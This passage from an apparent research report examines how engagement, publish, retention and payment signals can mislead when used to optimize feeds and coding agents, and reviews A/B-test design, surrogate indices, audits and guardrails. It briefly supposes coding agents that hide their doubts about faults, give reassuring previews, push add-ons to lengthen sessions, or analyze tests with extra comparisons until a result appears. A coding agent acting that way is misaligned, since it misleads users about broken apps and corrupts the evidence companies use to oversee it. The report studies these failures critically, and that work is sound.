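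Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed feed content more directly, using a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of people in the United States during the 2024 election campaign. The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 participants. One experiment moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in the feed, and the other inserted extra posts of this kind at random positions.

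Users who saw fewer hostile posts warmed toward the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more cooled by 2.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to roughly three years of change in American polarization. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, though the effect on emotions had faded by the final survey.

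No measure of engagement changed significantly, including likes, reposts and time spent, so an A/B test of this size that measured only engagement would have found no significant difference between the feeds. Users shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If that difference is real, a company running the same test on millions of users would detect it and keep the feed with more hostile posts.

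Most experiments have found that ranking changes have little effect on broader measures of welfare. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically move well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One survey of 100,000 Facebook users found no difference in well-being after a major change to Facebook's ranking. The evidence that ranking by engagement promotes content people say they don't want is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them unhappy.

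### Lower use at first, higher use later

Some companies have found that a less engaging product keeps users longer. Facebook's data scientists ran an experiment in which some users got only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. In a post quoted by *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they report that the users who got fewer notifications visited less at first. The gap gradually closed, and after a year these users were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number. On Instagram, Meta (2022) stopped choosing notifications by how likely users were to click. It instead sent notifications only when they were likely to change what the user did. This substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement.

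Ranking by quality signals has similarly reduced engagement at first and increased it later. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

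The likely explanation is that a misleading headline gets clicks immediately, while users' disappointment builds over months until they open the app less often. An experiment that ended after two weeks would have favored clickbait. But a user who never discovers that an article was false has no such reason to leave.

Failures may be underreported because companies choose which experiments to publish and the workshop's organizers believed that platforms should use more of these signals. Less engaging feeds also don't always increase long-term use. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users stayed less active throughout. The successful experiments showed that short-term use was a poor guide to long-term use, but none measured whether the additional visits benefited people.

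### Asking users directly

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey answers to rank videos. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that Meta's earlier rules had inferred from behavior, and with 63.2% of those identified by a model trained on the survey answers.

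Meta then tested the new model in ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta had trained the model to predict the ratings, so they had to improve somewhat if it worked at all. The increase in engagement is more informative because it means that using survey responses in ranking did not reduce activity during the test.

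But a company can choose its survey question to suit its business. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions that Meta asked viewers in 18 countries. Without any survey answers, a model predicted with 78.0% accuracy whether a user would return the next day. Adding users' answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised accuracy to 83.0%. Adding their answers about whether the video had been worth their time left it at 78.0%.

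If people came back because their time had been well spent, the second answer should also have helped predict retention. That it didn't is weak evidence that they come back for other reasons, because one video is a small part of anyone's day and the return question is close to a direct question about retention. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that "worth your time" is a low standard that most videos meet. Still, a company that kept only the questions that predicted retention would have dropped the one closest to user welfare.

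Meta used the return question to rank videos in a 14-day test. Clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, or about one more session in every 3,300.

### How coding agents compare

Coding agents share the conditions that caused problems in recommender feeds. Their signals are plentiful and easy to collect, as Cursor's 400 million daily Tab requests show. The optimization can be intense, since Cursor can deploy a new version of Composer several times a day. Companies also face pressure to grow, although Kleinberg's model suggests that a company without that pressure could make the same mistake. And engagement and conversion signals can both leave out harm to outsiders, such as the target of a hostile post or the dog owners in Marta's database.

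Most app builders optimize less intensively than feeds do, because they choose among a few versions of an agent, whereas a feed ranks posts for each user on every visit. Training agents on conversion signals could remove that difference. A feed can only pick from existing posts, but a coding agent writes its own replies, so training can shape its wording as well as its code.

The user's goal is much clearer with a coding agent than with a feed. Marta typed what she wanted at the start, whereas Milli and colleagues had to survey people about individual tweets to learn what they wanted. A browser test can also check whether an app does what the user asked, but not whether a tweet was worth reading. An app builder can therefore build a better quality signal than any feed has, at least for requirements that someone has written down.

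Behavior also misleads for different reasons. The user in Kleinberg's model can't stop despite knowing what the next item will be like, while Marta can stop whenever she likes but doesn't know what she is getting. Surveys help with the first problem because they give people a moment to reflect. Marta couldn't discover by reflecting that her form lacks a lock, so an app builder that copied Meta's surveys would learn whether she was pleased but nothing about double bookings.

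### Publishing

The evidence on impulsive behavior has little bearing on publishing. Marta published once, after four days of work, because the holidays were coming. Participants in the workshop found that deliberate actions that take effort, such as registering for an event, were better indicators of long-term retention than casual ones. Publishing is a deliberate action of this kind when the project is finished, but not when someone publishes a first draft to see it on a phone.

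YouTube's experience with clicks applies almost completely to publishes in app builders, because a publish shows that a preview was convincing before any customer has used the app, just as a click showed that a title was convincing before the viewer had seen the video. An app builder that switches to counting successful use, such as completed bookings, should expect its headline number to drop, as YouTube's views did, and shouldn't conclude from the drop that the agent has become worse.

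### Retention

The evidence from feeds is most relevant to retention, because the experiments measured retention or something close to it. In those experiments, ranking by engagement raised retention, quality signals could raise it further, and users' feelings could change noticeably while their use stayed the same. There is no obvious reason why an app builder's retention would be more sensitive to changes in users' feelings than a feed's.

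An agent can also make a session hard to leave. Suppose Marta's page has everything she wanted, but each reply ends with an offer to add something, such as a photo gallery, and she accepts half of the offers. By the formula for the second phase, she sends an average of one more request. If the company tests different wordings and finds one she accepts 80% of the time, she sends an average of four. The number of requests is the same whether she likes the additions or regrets them.

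The encouraging results on quality apply only to defects that users eventually notice. Fewer broken calendars should keep more customers, much as less clickbait did. Preventing double bookings might never measurably improve retention, so a company that waits for long-term data to justify the work might never do it.

Retention is also a weaker sign of quality for an app builder than for a feed, which has new posts every day. If Marta's page works, she may not need the builder for months, so a better agent could reduce her visits. The comparison with feeds may therefore understate the problem with using retention as a target for coding agents.

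### Payment

We learn least about payment from the feed experiments, because none of those described here measured it. Kleinberg's model is partly useful here because it separates the impulsive self, which controls whether the user looks at one more item, from the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app. Subscribing is more like opening the app. Marta had two weeks to think about it and wanted her own web address, so the warning from feeds about impulsive choices mostly doesn't apply to her decision.

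But in the model, a user's decision, on reflection, to open the app guarantees only that they expect to end up no worse off. With the longest possible session, their welfare is zero and they still open it. Similarly, Marta's subscription shows that she expects the page to be worth at least its price. It doesn't show how much more the page is worth, or which of two versions of the agent would have served her better. She also can't account for faults she doesn't know about.

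The evidence from feeds applies more to Marta's purchase of extra credits in the middle of a failed repair than to her subscription. By then she has spent the evening on her calendar, the agent says it has found the problem, and one more attempt costs little, so she decides on impulse within seconds.

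## What A/B tests can and cannot show about a coding agent

A careful A/B test can reveal that a new version of an agent serves users worse before the company releases it to everyone, but it can also miss a harmful change. OpenAI had favorable A/B results for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days of release. The risk of missing harm depends on what the company records, how many users it includes in the test and how long it waits.

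### What random assignment establishes

Without an experiment, a company can easily get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This happens because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. An app builder could find the same pattern in its own records, since someone who uses the agent every day sees more failed requests than someone who tries it once.

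Random assignment keeps heavy users from making one version look better than the other, because with enough users the two groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded.

An A/B test measures the effect on a recorded metric, which can change even when users' behavior doesn't. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing in which extra code slowed users down slightly, but recorded clicks went up. Some browsers drop the message reporting a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Similarly, if a new version of a coding agent made the editor report surviving code more reliably, measured edit persistence would rise even if users kept no more code than before.

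### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Even an accurately recorded change in behavior can mean the opposite of what it seems to. During another Bing experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10%, and revenue rose by over 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results. The bug counted as a great success by the long-term goals of Bing's executives, who wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

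Kohavi and colleagues worked out a better measure by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session.

The test's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. The number of searches per session is ambiguous, because more searches may mean that users can't find the answer, and fewer may mean that they have given up. The remaining part, sessions per user, should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

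A later Bing experiment supports this choice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bing deliberately made its results less relevant for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

An app builder's credit sales can be broken down the same way, into users, projects per user and credits per project. An agent that needed three attempts at every calendar would increase credits per project, at least until users lost patience. Projects per user is the closest equivalent of Bing's measure, but it changes slowly because a kennel needs only one booking page. It also doesn't reflect faults that users don't notice, such as Marta's form accepting double bookings, whereas Bing's users could see that their search results were bad.

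### How Google measured what users learn

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studies an effect that takes months to develop. A search page with more ads earns more at first, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads altogether.

Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. The group shown more ads also clicks more because it has more ads to click on, and this immediate effect varies with the season and is often larger than the slow change in habits. Google's researchers therefore showed both groups the same ads after the test, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. To track the change during the test, they compared people who had seen the new ads for weeks with people who saw them for only one day.

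Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. A short test that measured revenue might well have favored more ads.

An app builder could borrow this design by giving half of its users a new version of the agent for three months, then putting everyone on the same version. If the first half then got stuck more often than the other half, the cause would be a lasting effect of those three months, such as users' careless habits or apps that are harder to change. An ordinary A/B test would probably not reveal that the apps are harder to change, because a more capable agent can work around its own messy code for as long as the test lasts.

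Neither design measures harm to people outside the test. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that randomly assigning users to groups can't capture the effect on advertisers. Similarly, the app builder's tests don't measure harm to Marta's customers, because the app builder assigns Marta to a group and records what she does rather than what happens to her customers.

### How often short tests point the wrong way

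The Bing and Google cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues summarize a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-term ones. They suspected that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. In 2012, Microsoft's experimenters could not find any case in which a novelty effect, or users' slowness to adapt, had turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction.

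This is good evidence for short tests in general. But the workshop named three exceptions: changes to content quality, pricing experiments, and aggressive charging in games, where revenue rises at first and then falls as players leave. Critics of commercial signals worry about hidden defects and extra credits charged for repairs, which closely resemble the first and third exceptions. These comparisons also check a measure only against the same measure at a later date. If an agent's reassuring manner raised the publish rate in both the first week and the sixth month, the short test would have predicted the long-term result correctly without measuring whether the apps worked.

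### How many projects a test needs

A test can detect a small change only if it includes many projects. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula, which for a rate such as the publish rate comes to roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

Here n is the number of projects in each group, p is the starting rate and d is the smallest change the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from the conventions that a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the versions are equal and should detect a real change of size d 80% of the time. Because d is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many projects.

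| Assumed change | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Publish rate rises from 10% to 11% | 14,400 projects |
| Publish rate rises from 10% to 10.2% | 360,000 projects |
| Share of users who leave falls from 16% to 15.7% | About 240,000 users |
| Share of projects that cause a serious harm rises from 0.10% to 0.20% | About 16,000 projects |
| Share of projects that cause a serious harm rises from 0.10% to 0.11% | About 1.6 million projects |

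The second row matches Lovable's reported 2% gain in the publish rate, if that gain was relative and started from 10%. With 1.2 million new projects a week, Lovable could run that test in under five days, but the test in the last row would need every new project for almost three weeks. A company with 20,000 new projects a week would need about eight months for the test in the second row and three years for the one in the last row.

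The increase in harm in the last row is small, but at Lovable's volume it would mean 120 more harmed projects a week. The calculation assumes that the company hears about every additional case. If it heard about only one in ten, the recorded rate would rise from 0.010% to 0.011%, and the test would need 16 million projects per group. If it heard about none, a test of any size could not detect the increase.

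Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 50,000 projects per group, a true rise from 10% to 10.2% would reach statistical significance only about 18% of the time, when chance raised the measured gain to at least 0.37 percentage points, nearly double the real one.

Some of the winning changes would have no effect. Suppose one idea in ten raises the publish rate by 0.2 points and the rest do nothing. That success rate is in line with the low rates Kohavi and Longbotham quote from several companies. About 22% of the apparent improvements would then be false with 360,000 projects per group, and more than half would be false with 50,000.

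### Several projects by one user

The formula assumes that projects are independent, but one user's projects usually resemble each other. Some people publish everything they build and others never publish. In the extreme case where every user starts four projects and publishes either all or none of them, a user's other three projects add no information beyond the first, so the test in the second row would need 1.44 million projects per group instead of 360,000.

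Real cases fall in between. In an example by Zhou and colleagues at Apple, the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions per group, but accounting for the similarity between sessions by the same user raises that to 3,986. They also found that a real test planned for one week needed four weeks.

A company that ignores this in its analysis will also get false alarms more often than the usual 5% of the time. It could randomize by project instead of by user, but then Marta might get one version on Monday and another on Tuesday, and her experience with the first would affect how she used the second.

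### How tests of agents go wrong

Users who get a new agent may try it on everything for a week and then return to their usual habits. Excluding the first week helps with this novelty effect, but most trends that look like novelty are due to chance. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that in a three-week test of a change that does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain the final result 95% of the time. The cumulative result then drifts back toward zero, and an engineer hoping for a good result can mistake this drift for users warming to the change.

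With agents, the opposite of a novelty effect is also possible. As users discover that a new version is better, they may give it harder work and get stuck more often.

Engineers who check the results every day are tempted to stop as soon as the difference is significant. If they check ten times at regular intervals, a version that makes no difference will look significant at least once about 19% of the time. The remedy is to fix the duration in advance or to use statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

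Recording many measures creates a similar problem. With 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one will show a false effect is 64%. Kohavi and Longbotham still recommend computing hundreds of measures because they can reveal surprises, but they say the decision should rest on one main criterion.

Coding agents can make both mistakes more common when they analyze tests themselves. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) warns that an agent makes extra comparisons almost effortless. Its team now audits agents' sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and tests extended after someone has seen the results. Replit has particular reason to be as careful, because agents assemble the evidence for its launches.

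A worse version can have a higher satisfaction rate if the rate leaves out users who quit. Suppose 1,000 people try each version. With the old one, 500 finish a project and 400 of them (80%) say they are satisfied. The new version improves nobody's project and drives away 100 more people, including 40 of the 100 who would have been dissatisfied and 60 of the 400 who would have been satisfied. Of the 400 who finish, 340 (85%) are satisfied. The satisfaction rate has gone up, but 60 fewer people are satisfied. To avoid this error, the company should divide the number of satisfied users by the number it assigned to the version, including those who left after one message.

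Some users can also be worse off when the average improves. ZenML's case study of Replit mentions a change that made the agent slower and five times as expensive, which didn't suit people who wanted quick feedback. Replit learned that an improvement for one audience can make the product considerably worse for another. An app builder could look at non-coders separately, but it should decide to do so before the test so that it doesn't search through subgroups for a result it likes.

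Replit often runs several tests at once. Independent random assignment keeps the groups comparable, but two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose one test removes a security warning from the chat because the publishing screen also shows it, and another removes it from the publishing screen because the chat shows it. If both tests include everyone and split users evenly, a quarter of users get no warning. In each test, half the users who get the change still see the other warning, so the average harm measured is half the harm to users who see none. ZenML reports that Replit tries to keep track of which test caused which effect to detect such interactions.

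Earlier tests can affect later ones too. A bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, and their behavior had not fully recovered three months later. A company that reused the same groups for its next test would blame or credit the new change for effects of the earlier one. With a coding agent, these effects could last longer because users still have the apps that an earlier version built.

Even a well-run test leaves the company to interpret its measures. The first three rows of this table start from Replit's own examples.

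| Result | Welcome explanation | Unwelcome explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs longer | It does more useful work | It repeats failed steps | Count working features per run |
| Sessions cost less | It works more efficiently | It skips something useful, such as testing | Run both versions on the same tasks |
| Users sound less happy | They attempt harder projects | The agent fails at work it used to handle | Compare similar requests |
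| More apps go online | More apps work | Previews look more finished | Inspect a random sample of apps |

### What a test costs, and a faster alternative

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that online tests at Meta take weeks to reach statistical significance, take up engineers' time and may give users a worse agent in the meantime. To avoid exposing users to a worse agent, a company can run the new one in the background without showing anyone its output, but the results then vary from run to run.

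Their alternative turns past work by Meta's developers into a benchmark. The software looks for requests that each led to a single code change approved by other engineers. A language model discards requests that tests can't judge, such as those for changes to documentation or appearance. For each remaining request, the software removes the change from the current code, gives the original request to an agent, and runs tests that fail without the change and pass with it.

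The resulting benchmark has 132 tasks, and each of five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. The top three scored within about one percentage point of each other, too close for the benchmark to rank them. It can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones quickly, but it can't replace an A/B test for detecting small differences.

This benchmark uses user acceptance only to select tasks. Tests determine the score, so an agent can't raise it by pleasing anyone. But Jha and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The method would also be harder to apply to Marta's page, because no engineer approved her agent's work and it came with no tests.

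### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse for a change to ship, whatever the main metric does. Bing once tested ads with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, so the design would have passed a test of revenue alone, but the page loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement got worse. The team then made room for the links by showing fewer ads. The links still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no net harm to users by Bing's measures.

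An app builder could set guardrails on credits spent while stuck, complaints after publication, and the results of security scans. But a small test often misses a real harm. In a test with 360,000 projects per group, a rise in serious harm from 0.10% to 0.11% would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the company would see no significant harm and ship the change.

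Under a stricter rule, a team would ship a change only if the data rule out a rise larger than a set limit. When a test is too small to do that, the team would hold the change back instead of approving it. This is the safer mistake when the risk is a leak of private data, but it would also delay harmless changes such as a new button color.

### Long-term holdout groups

A long-term holdout group is a set of users who don't get new changes for months or years. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook uses one to measure the combined effect of many experiments. Losses too small for any single test to detect may add up to one large enough to see.

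Coding agents improve so fast that an ordinary holdout would be unfair to the users kept on an older model. They would lose far more than the company would learn, and the comparison would mostly show that newer models are better. A more useful test would give everyone the same model and withhold from the holdout group only the changes the company adopted because they raised a commercial signal, such as more polished previews or new upgrade prompts. If those changes helped users, the holdout group should end up with fewer working apps.

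A long test also includes people a short one misses. Someone who opens the builder on one random day a month has about a 23% chance of appearing in a one-week test, while a daily user is certain to appear. Short tests therefore give too much weight to heavy users and include few people like Marta.

### Predicting the long term from early signals

A company that can't wait six months for the result may try to predict it with a surrogate index, which estimates a long-term outcome from short-term measures. Suppose an app builder's records show that 30% of users who publish within two weeks are still paying after six months, compared with 5% of those who don't. If 10% of users publish within two weeks, the index is 7.5% (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%). If a new version raises that share to 12%, the index rises to 8%.

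*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the standard method:

- The company assigned the versions at random, or can account for how it assigned them.
- The version affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures.
- The link between those measures and the outcome is the same in the test as in the records behind the prediction.

The second assumption fails when the agent persuades users to publish. If the extra 2% of users publish because the agent has stopped mentioning its doubts, their apps may be less useful than other published apps, and fewer than 30% of these users may still be paying after six months. The index would then predict a gain that doesn't occur. A participant in the workshop described the same problem as "metric gaming". A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, then send everyone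 a notification on day 7. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

The method works fairly well under better conditions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with the actual results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how well the method works, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, and always predicting no effect would have been right that often. More informatively, 79% of the changes that would have been launched based on the index were also winners after 63 days, and they made up 65% of all the winners. None of them turned out to be significantly harmful by Netflix's measure. The researchers argue that short tests are still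 worthwhile because a company can run up to four times as many.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index closely matched effects on revenue over 18 months, while a policy that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. A good index can therefore be a better target than an early signal. But the index still predicts only revenue, so Marta's subscription would still count as a success even if her form could double-book a kennel. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for checking such predictions.

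### Auditing random apps and asking owners later

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by looking for faults directly instead of waiting for them to cause harm. Double bookings are rare, but the fault that allows them may be common. Suppose 40% of the booking apps built by the current agent have the fault, and a new version raises the share to 50%. By the same formula, an audit of about 800 apps, 400 from each version, would detect the difference. Detecting a rise in the resulting harm from 0.10% to 0.11% would take 3.2 million projects.

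An audit on this scale is feasible. Deng and colleagues' security audits took about 38 minutes of computing time per app, so 800 apps would take about 500 hours, or roughly a day on 20 machines, not counting human review. The auditors should work on copies of the apps that contain invented data, so that they don't read real customers' records, and they shouldn't know which version built which app.

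The result of an audit depends on which apps the company samples. In the earlier example of a hundred builds, the agent that warned users about suspected faults had 30 working apps and 8 broken ones online, so 79% of its published apps worked, compared with 65% for the current version. But it had built no more working apps than the current version. If the company audited only published apps, the new agent would appear to be better at building apps, when it was only better at warning users about faults. Sampling unpublished projects as well would let the company tell these two improvements apart.

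Audits find only the faults someone thinks to look for. A survey a few months later can reveal others. Marta might mention the Sunday arrivals she forgot to rule out, and the company could then add closed days to its test plans. The survey should go to a random sample from each version, including people who have stopped using the builder. Even so, those who reply may differ from those who don't, and no owner can report a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

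### What companies are known to do

Coding-agent companies have documented some of these checks, though mostly those that give quick answers.

| Check | Documented use at a coding-agent company |
|---|---|
| Tests that can block a release | Cursor runs test suites on each new version of Composer, and Replit uses ViBench |
| Monitoring of other measures | Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, and Replit follows cost and sentiment |
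| Withholding a change at random | Lovable withholds library advice in a small sample of sessions |
| Long-term holdout group | None known |
| Surrogate index | None known |
| Audit of random apps, compared by version | None known, though Lovable scans apps when users publish them |
| Later survey of owners, compared by version | None known |

Companies may well do more than they publish. But several of these checks would be easy to start, because the companies already assign users at random and keep records of the users' projects.

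### Using signals as an alarm

The evidence on A/B tests supports using commercial signals to check an agent, but not to define its goal. Engineers would choose changes because they improve correctness, as measured by tests and audits, and then watch the publish rate, the stuck rate and retention for signs that something had gone wrong. These signals are good at catching bad updates that a benchmark alone would let through, which is what Replit's A/B tests are meant to do.

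Using a signal only to reject the worst versions also optimizes for it less strongly. Measured by KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' work, keeping the better of two versions moves the selection toward the signal by 0.19, while rejecting only the worst 5% moves it by 0.05. Over a hundred independent choices, these add up to about 19 and 5, so small persuasive tricks have much less opportunity to accumulate when only the worst versions are rejected.

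Tests and audits are also proxies, and a company can choose the wrong ones. Replit engineer James Austin told the MLOps Community that his team at first optimized its agent only for SWE-bench, then realized it was building what was easy to measure, not necessarily what mattered. Replit's users wanted to build their own ideas from scratch, but SWE-bench tests repairs to existing code. Commercial signals can reveal this kind of mistake, so a company would be worse off ignoring them.

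The alarm shouldn't block a change automatically, though. An automatic rule would reject the agent that warned users about suspected faults, because fewer apps went online, and a company that applied the rule to every release would never ship an agent that gave honest warnings. Engineers who checked the eight apps that the warnings had kept offline would find that all of them were broken.
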